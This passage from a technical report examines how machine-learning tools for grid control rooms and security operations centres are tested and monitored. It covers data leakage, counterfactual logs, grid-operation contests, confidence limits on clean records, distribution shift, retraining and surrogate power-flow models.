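A model can score well because information about the test answers leaked into its training. Arp and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the papers they reviewed made at least some use of data that would not be available in practice. Researchers can easily cause leakage by accident. A password-guessing attack produces thousands of nearly identical network flows, and if researchers divide flows at random, some go into training and their near-copies into the test. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) repeated common experiments, found leakage of this kind, and obtained lower scores with a stricter division of the data.

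One remedy is to keep each recording whole. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) assigns every recording of attack traffic either to training or to the test, and compares the result with that of a random division. Another remedy is to train on earlier traffic and test on later traffic. When Zaro did this with three of the detectors, they still caught 96.2 to 99.8 per cent of familiar attacks, but the false-positive rate rose from about 1 per cent to between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent. On a million harmless events, that would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alerts.

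A model can also score well by using a clue that happens to match the label in the test data. Arp and colleagues trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app shops. It caught 96.4 per cent of the malicious apps, but only 84.6 per cent when all the apps came from Google Play. A Google Play web address was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the model had partly learned to recognise which shop an app came from.

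With language models, researchers often cannot rule out leakage, because developers seldom disclose their training data, which may include a public test. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) added 20 per cent of the test data to a model's fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts it to a task, and its F1 score rose by between 0.08 and 0.11. They also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine common errors in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of these errors. Arp and colleagues had reported an equivalent figure of 22 per cent for older work, but they used a different list of errors.

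### Whether the score measures what matters

The F1 score depends on the base rate because precision depends on it. About 27 per cent of the connections in Zaro's ordinary test were attacks, and the detectors had F1 scores of about 0.986. On the earlier log with 20 malicious events in a million, a detector that caught every attack and flagged 1 per cent of harmless events would score 0.004.

A single score also combines errors of very different importance. In the Android experiment, the detector's accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points when the apps came from the same app store, but the share of malicious apps it caught fell by almost 12 points.

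Few studies measure results in a working security operations centre. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* surveys 87 studies. Nine used real alerts from security centres or reported on operational use, 65 relied on public test datasets, and 13 relied on simulations or other limited evidence.

### Why tests of grid tools rely on simulation

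A control room that had two severe disturbances a year would need a century to collect records of 200. The early records would by then be of little use, because the grid would have different lines, power stations and customers. Each record would also show only one course of events, at one level of demand and with one set of lines already out for maintenance.

Simulation makes up for the lack of data. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) used a library of 28,000 simulated days, or about 77 years of operation. The labels are consistent because the same equations determine whether a line overloads in every case.

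A simulated test can include only the failures its builders modelled. If they assume that every breaker opens on command, the test will have no cases in which a breaker sticks. The builders also decide how often each kind of event occurs, so an average score over simulated events partly reflects their choice of frequencies.

Some direct evidence of the difference comes from industrial control, a neighbouring field. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compared detectors of deliberate disturbances on a simulated process and in a real plant, with a fixed allowance of false alarms. Detection rates from the simulator did not hold in the plant, where the neural detectors had the lowest rates. Detectors that ranked higher on one tended to rank higher on the other, so a simulator may help in choosing between tools even when its scores are wrong. The comparison covers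 only two processes, both in steady operation, and does not identify the cause of the difference.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even a complete record of real operation would not show what would have happened if the operator had not acted, and a test needs that information. This is called the counterfactual problem. If a tool warns that line B will overload and the operator shifts generation in time, line B never overloads, and the log looks the same as it would if the warning had been false.

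The resulting error can be large. Suppose a tool warns of 100 line overloads, 40 of which would happen if nobody acted. Operators act on 80 of the warnings, including 36 of those 40, and prevent all 36 overloads. The log then contains only four overloads, so precision calculated from it would be 4 per cent, although the true figure is 40 per cent. A new model trained on the same log would learn to classify the conditions before the 36 prevented overloads as safe.

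The log is also a poor basis for judging recommendations, because it records only the result of the action the operator chose. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) lists outcome bias, judging a decision by its result rather than by how it was made, among the errors an assistant should help operators avoid. People who test the assistant can show the same bias if they approve a reckless switching action because it ended well, as it usually will on a calm afternoon.

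Engineers can partly solve the problem on the grid by rerunning the calculation without the operator's action, or with the tool's action in its place, if the control room has saved the state of the network. Marot and colleagues at RTE, the French grid operator, explain that operators already try out remedies by hand in a simulator before choosing one. If control rooms saved those trials, they would have a record of some of the rejected alternatives.

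After a SOC locks an account, an investigation may still establish whether the login was malicious, but nobody can calculate what the intruder would have done if the account had stayed open. Any estimate of the harm the lock prevented is therefore a guess, which is one reason the cost of a missed attack is so hard to estimate.

### The grid-operation contests

The best-known public tests of software that recommends or takes grid actions are the "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests, which use a simulator from RTE. In the 2022 contest, an agent had to run a grid of 118 substations and 186 lines for seven days, in five-minute steps. It could change how lines connect inside a substation, raise or lower the output of power stations, cut wind and solar output, and charge or discharge storage. At random moments, the simulator disconnected a line. Any line that stayed above its limit for more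 than a few steps tripped, which could overload other lines, and a blackout ended the run.

The main aim was to keep the grid running until the end of the week, and the secondary aim was to limit the cost of energy losses and of changing generation. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning approach, which adapted AlphaZero, a method developed for chess and Go in which a neural network proposes moves and a search explores their consequences. The paper compares several agents over 520 simulated weeks.

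| Agent | Share of time steps survived | Average generation moved or cut (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 19.2% | 0 |
| Switches connections, testing 25 options in simulation | 65.3% | 0 |
| Changes generation and storage only | 74.5% | 989 |
| Combines switching with changes in generation | 82.1% | 396 |

The combined agent kept the grid running for longer than the conventional method and changed generation by 60 per cent less. It still lost an average of one and a quarter days out of every seven. This average does not show how many blackouts occurred, because the time lost to a blackout ranges from a few hours if it happens on Sunday to the whole week if it happens on Monday. The contest's designers also made the task deliberately hard, so the average does not predict how such an agent would perform on a real grid.

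The contests leave out much of an operator's work. The agent receives a complete description of the grid, whereas a control room has to estimate the grid's condition from late and faulty readings. Real substations can have more ways to connect lines than the simulated ones. Dorfer and colleagues note that operators have other remedies, such as paying customers to use less electricity, and that operators deal with most overloads well in advance. Most importantly, the agents act without a human operator, so the scores do not show whether an operator would understand a recommendation, accept it or notice that it was wrong.

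Results in simulation also depend on which score a researcher reports. De Jong and colleagues trained neural networks to copy the choices of a slower program on a 14-substation grid. Two of the researchers work at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator that developed GridOptions. The best type of network matched the program's choice in only 78.5 per cent of test cases, yet it kept the grid running through 96.7 per cent of simulated days when no lines failed. Often several actions would have worked, but only the program's choice counted as correct in the accuracy score.

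The accuracy of a simpler type of network fell from 76.6 to 34.7 per cent on outages that were missing from the training data, but the share of days it completed fell only from 86.3 to 83.7 per cent. The unfamiliar outages were easier, however, since an agent that did nothing completed 54.2 per cent of the days with those outages and 46.6 per cent of the others. The training data and the accuracy figures also exclude every day that the slower program failed to complete.

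### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tool gives no bad advice in 200 serious contingencies. If its true failure rate is q, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − q)²⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − q)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5 per cent

The test shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent. When the number of cases is large, this upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases.

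| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In a control room with 50 serious contingencies a year, a failure rate of 1.5 per cent would mean one piece of bad advice about every 16 months. The true rate may be much lower, but 200 cases without a failure are too few to show that. If one of the 200 had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.35 per cent.

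The calculation also assumes that the 200 cases are a fair sample of those that arise in service. If they are ten variations on each of 20 situations, and the tool handles all ten variations alike, the test effectively has only 20 cases and the limit is 13.9 per cent. A simulator can supply 30,000 contingencies overnight, but the 0.01 per cent limit then applies only to the simulated grid.

Security centres have even fewer cases. The US supercomputing centre described earlier had 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Even if a detector had caught all 11, its false-negative rate could still have been as high as about 24 per cent.

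### Replay and silent trials

In a replay, engineers feed a tool recorded data in the order it arrived and compare its output with what happened. Replay requires few resources, and the data contain real faults. But the recording reflects the operator's actions, so once the tool recommends a different action, the recorded flows no longer apply and a simulator has to supply the rest. Replay is therefore better for testing forecasts and alerts than recommended actions.

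In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data while the people on shift work without seeing its output. It cannot use information from the future, and it has to handle the real base rate, missing readings and slow connections. Nobody acts on its advice, so its mistakes do no harm. Sophos used a similar check when its analysts reviewed a sample of the alerts that its triage model would have closed.

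If the tool and the operator disagree in 40 of 1,000 cases, reviewers can manage to examine all 40, but examining only those misses every case in which both were wrong. If the reviewers also check 100 of the 960 agreements, chosen at random, and find no mistakes, the agreements could still include up to about 25 shared errors, at 95 per cent confidence. A silent trial also has to run for years to include many severe events, and it cannot show how operators would respond to the advice, because they never see it.

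### Simulator examinations

Control-room trainees already take examinations in simulators, and examiners can test software in the same way. The most thorough example is *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the basic course that NATS, the main UK air traffic control provider, gives its trainees. Developers had about 30 practice exercises but could not see the examination exercises. In each examination, instructors watched three half-hour runs and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination. An assessor then read their reports and decided whether the agent was satisfactory in each area.

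Of the two agents, Hawk followed rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon searched for efficient flight paths. Neither was a trained model. In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas, and Falcon was unsatisfactory in all except coordination. In August, after revisions, Hawk passed in every area except safety.

In their safety summaries, neither assessor recorded a loss of separation, where aircraft come too close together. The aircraft stayed apart in Hawk's second examination, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. To ensure separation, controllers have to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. Hawk would have received full marks if the score had counted only losses of separation.

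The same difference exists on the grid. A test that counted only overloads would pass a tool that recommended moving just 100 MW of generation to relieve line B in the earlier example. An examiner would fail it, because the grid still could not withstand the loss of line C.

Expert grades also have weaknesses. At least seven instructors separately graded each of 19 recorded runs, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well above chance but far from complete. The developers revised Hawk after reading the assessor's comments. The paper describes only one set of three examination exercises, so the second examination probably reused them, and some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

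Three runs are also far too few to estimate a failure rate, since three runs without a failure would exclude only rates above 63 per cent. The examination is useful because the examiners explain what was wrong with a method before it had caused an accident. However, it tested agents that gave the instructions themselves. To test decision support, the examiners would need to put a person and the tool in the simulator together and compare the results with those of people working alone.

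## Models that go out of date as the grid and the attacker change

A tool can pass a fair test and still get worse in service, because the test describes the grid, or the attackers, at the time when engineers collected the data. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in service. Write x for the model's inputs and y for the correct answer. The probability of meeting a particular case can be split in two ways:

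P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Any of three things can change: the distribution of the inputs, P(x); the base rate, P(y); or the relation between an input and its correct answer, P(y | x).

| What changes | On the grid | In cyber defence |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A heatwave is hotter than any day in the training data | A company installs new software, and its harmless activity fills the logs with unfamiliar programs |
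| The base rate | A better form cuts the share of outage requests with a fault | A criminal group starts a campaign, and the share of malicious logins triples |
| The relation | New rooftop solar panels lower the demand that goes with a sunny noon | The SOC blocks a malicious address, so alerts about it no longer need investigation |

A change in the base rate alters a tool's precision even if the tool handles each kind of case as well as before. The outage checker described earlier had a precision of 27 per cent when 2 per cent of requests had a fault. If that share falls to 0.5 per cent, precision falls to 8 per cent.

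The term "concept drift" is ambiguous. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) quotes a standard definition that covers only changes in the relation between input and answer, but many security papers use the term for any change in the data.

### Shift, random error and rare events

Every forecast has random errors that scatter around zero, so it takes many cases to distinguish them from the persistent or one-sided errors that shift produces.

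*Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez, 2026) gives an example from the Texas grid. Operators schedule reserve, or spare capacity, a day ahead to cover the gap between forecast and actual net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. A model retrained every month set the reserve, which was intended to cover the gap in 90 per cent of hours. In 2024 and 2025 it covered the gap in 85.79 per cent of hours, falling short in about 2,490 of 17,544 hours instead of the expected 1,754.

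Chance is unlikely to explain why the miss rate was 4.2 percentage points above its target. Even if all 24 hours of a day always missed together, chance would normally move the rate by no more than about 2.2 points over 731 independent days. The excess came entirely from upward reserve, which ran short in 9.27 per cent of hours, while downward reserve ran short in 4.95 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent each. Shift may not explain the whole shortfall, since a model that fits its training data too closely can miss such a target even when nothing has changed.

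Rare events that were always possible are a different problem from changes in the grid or the attacker. A cold spell with a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year has a 60 per cent chance of being absent from ten years of records. A model trained on records without one will handle it badly, even if the climate and the grid have not changed. Retraining on recent months will not help, but longer records or simulation might.

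### Demand forecasts on a changing grid

The lockdowns of 2020 are the best-documented sudden shift. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied the type of model that the French electricity company EDF relies on most, which adds up separate effects for temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. Its average error rose from 1.39 per cent in the six and a half months before lockdown to 4.83 per cent in the first month. The model kept forecasting too much demand because weekday demand had come to resemble Saturday demand.

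| Version of the forecast | Error, first month | Error, mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Updated after each observation | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Updated, with the date of the break supplied | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Corrected using Italian data | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of all versions | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Plain updating barely helped because a few weeks of new data had little weight against years of old data. It worked once the researchers gave the program the date of the break, so that it could give less weight to earlier data. Italy had locked down a week before France, and the correction based on Italian data was the most useful one on the first two days. Italian demand then recovered sooner than French demand, and the correction became worse than none. The Saturday forecast was poor by itself, but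 it improved the combined forecast in the first month because its underestimates offset the others' overestimates. All these errors are slightly lower than they would be in real use, because the researchers used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

Updating a model with new data was not always enough. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), a random forest updated with lockdown data still had an error of 8.20 per cent, so the researchers added data on people's movements. The fall in demand was also temporary. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) puts it at 5.6 gigawatts (GW) in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, and demand rebounded quickly when restrictions ended. A model that had fully adapted to lockdown would then have forecast too little demand.

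Data centres cause a more lasting shift. According to *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026), the US utility Dominion Energy supplies about 5 GW to data centres, or 15 to 20 per cent of its demand, and this load depends little on temperature outside summer. These figures imply a total demand of about 25 to 33 GW, so a forecast that left out another 1 GW of data centres would be 3 to 4 per cent too low. That is about as large as the extra error in the first month of the French lockdown.

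A model that uses yesterday's demand as an input will soon correct its forecast of total demand, but it may still get the location of that demand wrong. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) points out that data centres cluster, so forecast errors do not cancel out and their local effects are larger. A data centre's demand pattern also depends on its workload. In the examples in *A Power-Trajectory Framework for Data Center Participation in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026), training an AI model draws power for long periods with repeated swings, while answering users' requests causes short, irregular peaks. Switching from one to the other changes a data centre's demand even if the weather and calendar stay the same.

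Solar panels and batteries change how demand on the grid varies with the weather. Suppose a town uses 100 MW at noon on a sunny day, and the output of its rooftop panels grows from 10 to 30 MW. The grid now has to supply 70 MW, but a model trained on the earlier data forecasts 90 MW. If households then add batteries that charge at noon, demand on the grid rises again. Operators often cannot see the cause of such changes. In Texas, for example, Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues had no separate record of output from customers' own panels, which appears only as lower demand. ERCOT lists the need to tune models continuously as one of its obstacles to using machine learning, because the grid sometimes changes very fast.

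A change in network layout can suddenly make a model wrong. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of line A's 400 MW shifted to line B when A tripped, which took B to 740 MW. If another line is out for maintenance, the share might be 80 per cent, and B would carry 820 MW, above its fifteen-minute limit of 800 MW. A model trained on the old layout would still predict 740 MW, which is within the limit. Operators know the dates of planned work in advance, so they can recalculate the flows for the new layout.

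### Detectors tested in time order

Testing a detector on newer data than it was trained on guards against leakage and shows how quickly the detector ages. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) made this common practice. It evaluated two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. When training and test apps came from all three years, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, Drebin averaged 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

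Testing on an unrealistically high share of malware could hide this decline. When Drebin was trained on data that was 90 per cent malware, it scored 0.94 on later apps if 90 per cent of them were also malware, but only 0.45 if the share was a realistic 10 per cent.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the test to a million apps over twelve years. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The detector that scored best on apps from those years performed as follows on later apps:

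| Apps tested | F1 score | Malware missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Results varied widely from year to year. The data for some recent years contain little malware, which lowers the F1 score even if the detector is no worse, so the miss rate is the better measure of performance. The false-positive rate halved as the detector got worse, so a security operations centre that judged the detector by its number of false alerts would have thought it was improving.

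Harmless activity changes as well. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) studied detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to contact its controllers, each trained on addresses from 2017 to 2019. Between 2020 and 2025, the miss rate of the paper's own detector rose from 4.0 to 6.7 per cent and its false-positive rate from 3.3 to 9.7 per cent. About a third of the million most popular addresses change in a year, and new legitimate ones, such as the abbreviated name of a Serbian city's bus service, can look like random letters. Most of the rise in false positives came in 2024. By then the yearly sample of legitimate addresses had shrunk from 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million, so a change in the sample may explain part of the rise.

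Network intrusion detectors can fail within days. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), three detectors trained on traffic from Monday to Thursday caught only 8 to 18 per cent of attacks on Friday. Two of the three still gave an attack a higher score than a harmless connection about 85 per cent of the time, but most attacks scored below the fixed threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but choosing it would have required some labelled traffic from Friday.

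Studies differ on which models last longest. A neural network aged better than simpler methods in the Android study by Pendlebury and colleagues. The same was true in Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025), *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, which uses real traffic from 2011, 2016 and 2021. In Zaro's tests, the random forest did better than the neural networks, but its detection of unfamiliar attacks fell from 76 to 70 per cent when it was trained only on the earlier part of each recording.

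### When the organisation changes its own criteria

Identical alerts can need different responses a month apart. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a known malicious address. The SOC first passes on every alert about it for investigation, but analysts can close identical alerts once the company's firewall blocks the address.

REFINE is a method for keeping a language-model agent up to date with such changes. The agent triages alerts by following a written guide, which a language model drafts from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them, then revises repeatedly. The model may release a guide only if an agent following it escalates every real threat among the 100. If no guide meets that test, analysts handle the alerts. Chen and colleagues tested the guides on 150 later alerts of each type from a company's SOC.

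| Type of alert | Correct, earlier alerts | Correct, later alerts | Threats caught, later alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 78.0% | 63.0% | 100% of 66 |
| Suspicious programs | 76.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% of 60 |
| Access to stored passwords | 90.7% | 53.7% | 100% of 19 |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100% of 5 |

The agent met the rule of no missed threats for three types of alert but not for suspicious programs, where it missed about one threat in five. Even with no misses among 19 threats, the true miss rate could be as high as 15 per cent, and with none among five it could be as high as 45 per cent.

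The largest fall, for access to stored passwords, was mainly due to new programs rather than revised criteria. Almost 88 per cent of the harmless alerts in the later period came from programs that were absent from the earlier one, such as new security software. The agent correctly closed 87.5 per cent of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4 per cent of those from new ones. Chen and colleagues designed REFINE for changes in how alerts relate to decisions, but the main change they measured was in the inputs.

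### Why attackers change faster when detection works

The grid mostly changes for reasons unrelated to the forecasting model, such as the opening of a new data centre. Sometimes the forecast itself has a mild effect on demand. A forecast of scarce power can raise the price, and customers who respond to the price then use less power than forecast.

Attackers change their methods because detection works. Lee and colleagues found newer malware that generates pronounceable addresses, apparently to resemble names chosen by people. Haque and colleagues describe SoumniBot, an Android program that scrambles the file that lists an app's contents, one of the files detectors read.

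A model's detection rate can fall even if the model stays the same and attackers invent no new methods. Suppose half of all attackers use method A, which a detector catches 95 per cent of the time, and half use method B, which it catches 40 per cent of the time. The detector catches 67.5 per cent of attacks. If attackers who keep getting caught switch to B until 90 per cent of all attackers use it, the detector catches only 45.5 per cent. Attackers can also falsify the data a model receives, but changing their own behaviour is often enough to lower the detection rate.

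New lines and data centres have connection dates, so engineers can forecast and simulate part of the change on the grid. A security operations centre (SOC) gets no notice before attackers change their methods, and a better detector gives them a stronger reason to do so.

### Monitoring the inputs

The quickest check compares recent inputs with the training data, and it needs no labels. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested three such checks. One draws a boundary around typical training samples and tracks the ratio

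r = samples outside the boundary / samples inside it

If the share of samples that fall outside rises from 5 to 15 per cent, r rises from 0.05 to 0.18 and the program retrains the classifier. In 400 experiments with four kinds of classifier, those retrained only after such a signal were nearly as accurate as those retrained at regular intervals, and they were retrained less often.

Input monitoring cannot detect a change that affects only the relation between the inputs and the correct output. For example, an alert about a malicious address looks the same before and after the firewall blocks that address, though the right response may differ. Input monitoring is also insensitive to changes in rare events, because a doubling of attacks from 20 to 40 in a million events hardly changes the overall pattern of inputs. Many real changes in the inputs are harmless, so the monitor also raises false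 alarms.

### Monitoring errors once the truth is known

Measuring errors directly is more reliable, provided that the correct answers arrive in time. On the grid they usually do. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues corrected the Texas reserve with a simple daily rule, where a is the miss rate used to size the reserve and m is the share of hours missed that day:

new a = old a + 0.005 × (0.10 − m)

After a day with 30 per cent of hours missed, a falls from 0.100 to 0.099, and the reserve grows slightly. A version with separate rules for upward and downward reserve brought the miss rates to 4.85 and 4.60 per cent, but needed 14 per cent more reserve on average than the uncorrected model. The correction always comes late. The deadline for Tuesday's schedule passes on Monday morning, so Monday's errors first affect Wednesday. The rule also controls only the long-run average, so it offers little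 protection in the first days of a sudden change.

In cyber defence, it can take much longer to learn whether a prediction was right. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on an app settle only after about a year. Attacks missed among closed alerts may never be discovered. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that analysts check a sample of closed alerts, and that a new guide be produced after a single missed threat or a large drop in accuracy.

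Checking a random sample of closed alerts is a slow way to find missed attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose a tool closes 1,000 alerts a day, including two for real attacks, and analysts check 50 of them at random. They have about a 10 per cent chance each day of finding a missed attack. On average it takes them ten days to find the first, and by then the tool has closed alerts for about 20 real attacks.

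### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A model can also pass unfamiliar cases to a person instead of classifying them. Pendlebury and colleagues tried this with both Android detectors. Drebin's average F1 score rose from 0.58 to 0.72, but the detector set aside 10,283 of roughly 72,000 apps. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so labelling those apps would take about 130 working days. MaMaDroid set aside 3,595 apps, and its score fell from 0.32 to 0.28. Abstaining only helps if a model is less confident when it is wrong, and a model can misclassify malware that imitates harmless software with high confidence.

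Abstentions also rise when conditions change. If REFINE's agent had abstained on every unfamiliar program in the later password alerts, analysts would have received about 115 of the 131 harmless alerts. That would have been safe but would have saved them almost no work. A grid operator with fifteen minutes to act in an unusual emergency has the same difficulty if a tool stops giving advice.

### Retraining, and how it goes wrong

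Retraining is the usual remedy, and its main cost is labels. Pendlebury and colleagues compared several budgets over two years.

| Apps labelled for retraining | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709, the least certain 1% each month | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189, the least certain 10% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988, all of them | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling the most uncertain cases recovers over half of the possible gain for Drebin with about nine days of work. *DRMD* (2025) combines selective labelling with abstention in one detector. Even full retraining does not restore the scores from the test that mixed all three years. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) also found that retrained classifiers may still be inconsistent over time. Lee and colleagues found that detectors trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but got much worse within one or two years.

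Retraining can also pass a model's mistakes on to its replacement. If a triage tool closes 30 of 100 alerts from a new kind of attack, and the SOC records every closed alert as harmless, the next model trains on 70 correct labels and 30 wrong ones. It will probably close more such alerts than the last. The SOC can prevent this by training only on alerts that analysts have labelled, including a random sample of those the tool closed. If analysts label one in twenty closed alerts, each should count twenty times in training so that closed alerts keep their proper weight. Retraining on grid logs has the same problem when conditions that would have caused an overload are labelled safe because the overload was prevented.

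Apart from faulty updates that stop a whole system, the most awkward failure is an update that fixes one error and brings back another. This happened in one of REFINE's runs. With the first guide for password alerts, the agent caught all eight threats among the 100 earlier alerts, but only 56 per cent of its decisions were correct. A revision that added an exception for trusted programs raised that share to 86 per cent, but the agent then missed two of the threats. With two further revisions, the agent got every alert right in the batch of five they were meant to fix, but only 22 and 21 per cent right on the full set. Chen and colleagues caught these faults because they tested each revision on all 100 alerts.

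Software engineers guard against such regressions by testing every new version on a permanent collection of past failures. Chen and colleagues reject that approach for triage because old decisions would tie the agent to criteria the SOC no longer uses. They draw a new set of recent alerts for each test instead, but that set may contain no example of last year's most dangerous attack. A SOC could keep the old cases and have an analyst review their labels whenever the criteria change. This would take a few hours for eight threats but would be ongoing work for several thousand. Grid engineers can update much of their collection automatically by recalculating which lines overload after each change to the network.

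## Checking advice against physical limits

Testing, monitoring and retraining reduce the number of errors in a model's advice, but some always remain. Control rooms can also calculate the effect of a recommendation before anyone acts on it. These physical calculations take time, so researchers have trained surrogate models to approximate them faster. The surrogates' own errors then need checking.

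### Why a low average error is not enough

An average counts all errors alike, but the harm an error does depends on how close the equipment is to its limit. A reading 3 percentage points too low is harmless when a line is at 60 per cent of its limit, but hides an overload when the line is at 102 per cent. Voltage also has hard limits that keep it in a narrow band around its normal value. Stability, the ability of generators to keep turning in step after a disturbance, has a limit too, because a generator that falls out of step has to disconnect.

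Advice about the cheapest way to run the grid is especially sensitive to small errors, because the cheapest plan often loads some lines to their limits to get as much power as possible from the cheapest stations. A large grid also has many limits that a plan could break. If a plan had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of overloading each of 411 lines, about a third of plans would overload at least one. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue more generally that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes operations, because rare conditions can account for most of the harm.

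### What surrogates gain in speed and lose in accuracy

Researchers have built surrogates for three main calculations:

- Power flow gives the voltages and line flows that result from a given pattern of generation, demand and connections.
- Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generation plan that respects the limits.
- Security assessment decides whether the grid would stay within its limits after each contingency.

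The full AC equations include reactive power, which supports voltage but delivers no net energy. A common simplification, the DC approximation, omits reactive power and treats voltage magnitudes as fixed. Researchers measure the size of a test grid in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

Neural networks can be much faster than conventional grid calculations. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) reports that assessing an operating point on a 14-bus grid took 0.22 seconds conventionally and 0.07 milliseconds with a neural network. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses. One predicts generator settings, leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow program, and is 40 to 140 times faster than full optimisation. The other predicts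 every voltage directly and is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster.

The faster design no longer guarantees that supply matches demand. On the 793-bus grid, the average mismatch at individual loads was about 10 per cent, but total supply was within 1 per cent of demand because errors in different places cancelled out.

Accurate voltages do not guarantee accurate line flows either. Grid quantities are often expressed "per unit", as multiples of a base value, so a normal voltage is about 1 per unit. Giraud and colleagues note that on a connection with very low impedance, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit can produce a current error of about 50 per unit. *PhyPro-FM* (2026) reports that several existing models had maximum line-flow errors of tens of per unit. On the usual base of 100 megavolt-amperes, ten per unit is about 1,000 MW.

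In security assessment, the most serious error is to classify an unsafe grid as safe. The hardest case that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tried was a 162-bus grid with uncertain wind and demand. The neural network classified 90.5 per cent of points correctly, but 609 of the 3,757 points it labelled safe, about one in six, were unsafe.

Newer surrogates cover many grids with one model. Microsoft's *GridSFM*, trained on 200 grids and over half a million scenarios, predicts an optimal power flow in milliseconds. *Two collaborative efforts with Microsoft Research* (2026) reports that it runs at roughly 1,000 times the speed of a full AC solver, on grids of 500 to 80,000 buses.

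Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, tested the smaller, open version of GridSFM by giving it different descriptions of the same grid. Renumbering a grid's buses should change only the labels, but on a 14-bus grid it changed a prediction of reactive power by 30 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). If that grid has only one best plan, at least one of the two predictions was wrong by 15 MVAr or more. Fourteen buses is far below the model's intended range, but renumbering also changed its predictions on grids of at least 500 buses. Untrained copies of the model failed nearly the same tests, so the fault lay in how the software represents a grid, and more training data would probably not have removed it. Changes to the code removed some of the inconsistencies, but Nair and colleagues could not show that any fix preserved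 both accuracy and compliance with physical limits on every grid.

### A surrogate that hides an overload

A very small example shows how a surrogate can pass every test and fail at the limit. Let x be the true loading of a line, with 1 as its limit, and let the surrogate report

s(x) = x − 4 · max(0, x − 0.9)

| True loading | Reported loading | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
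| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 100% | 60% | 40 |

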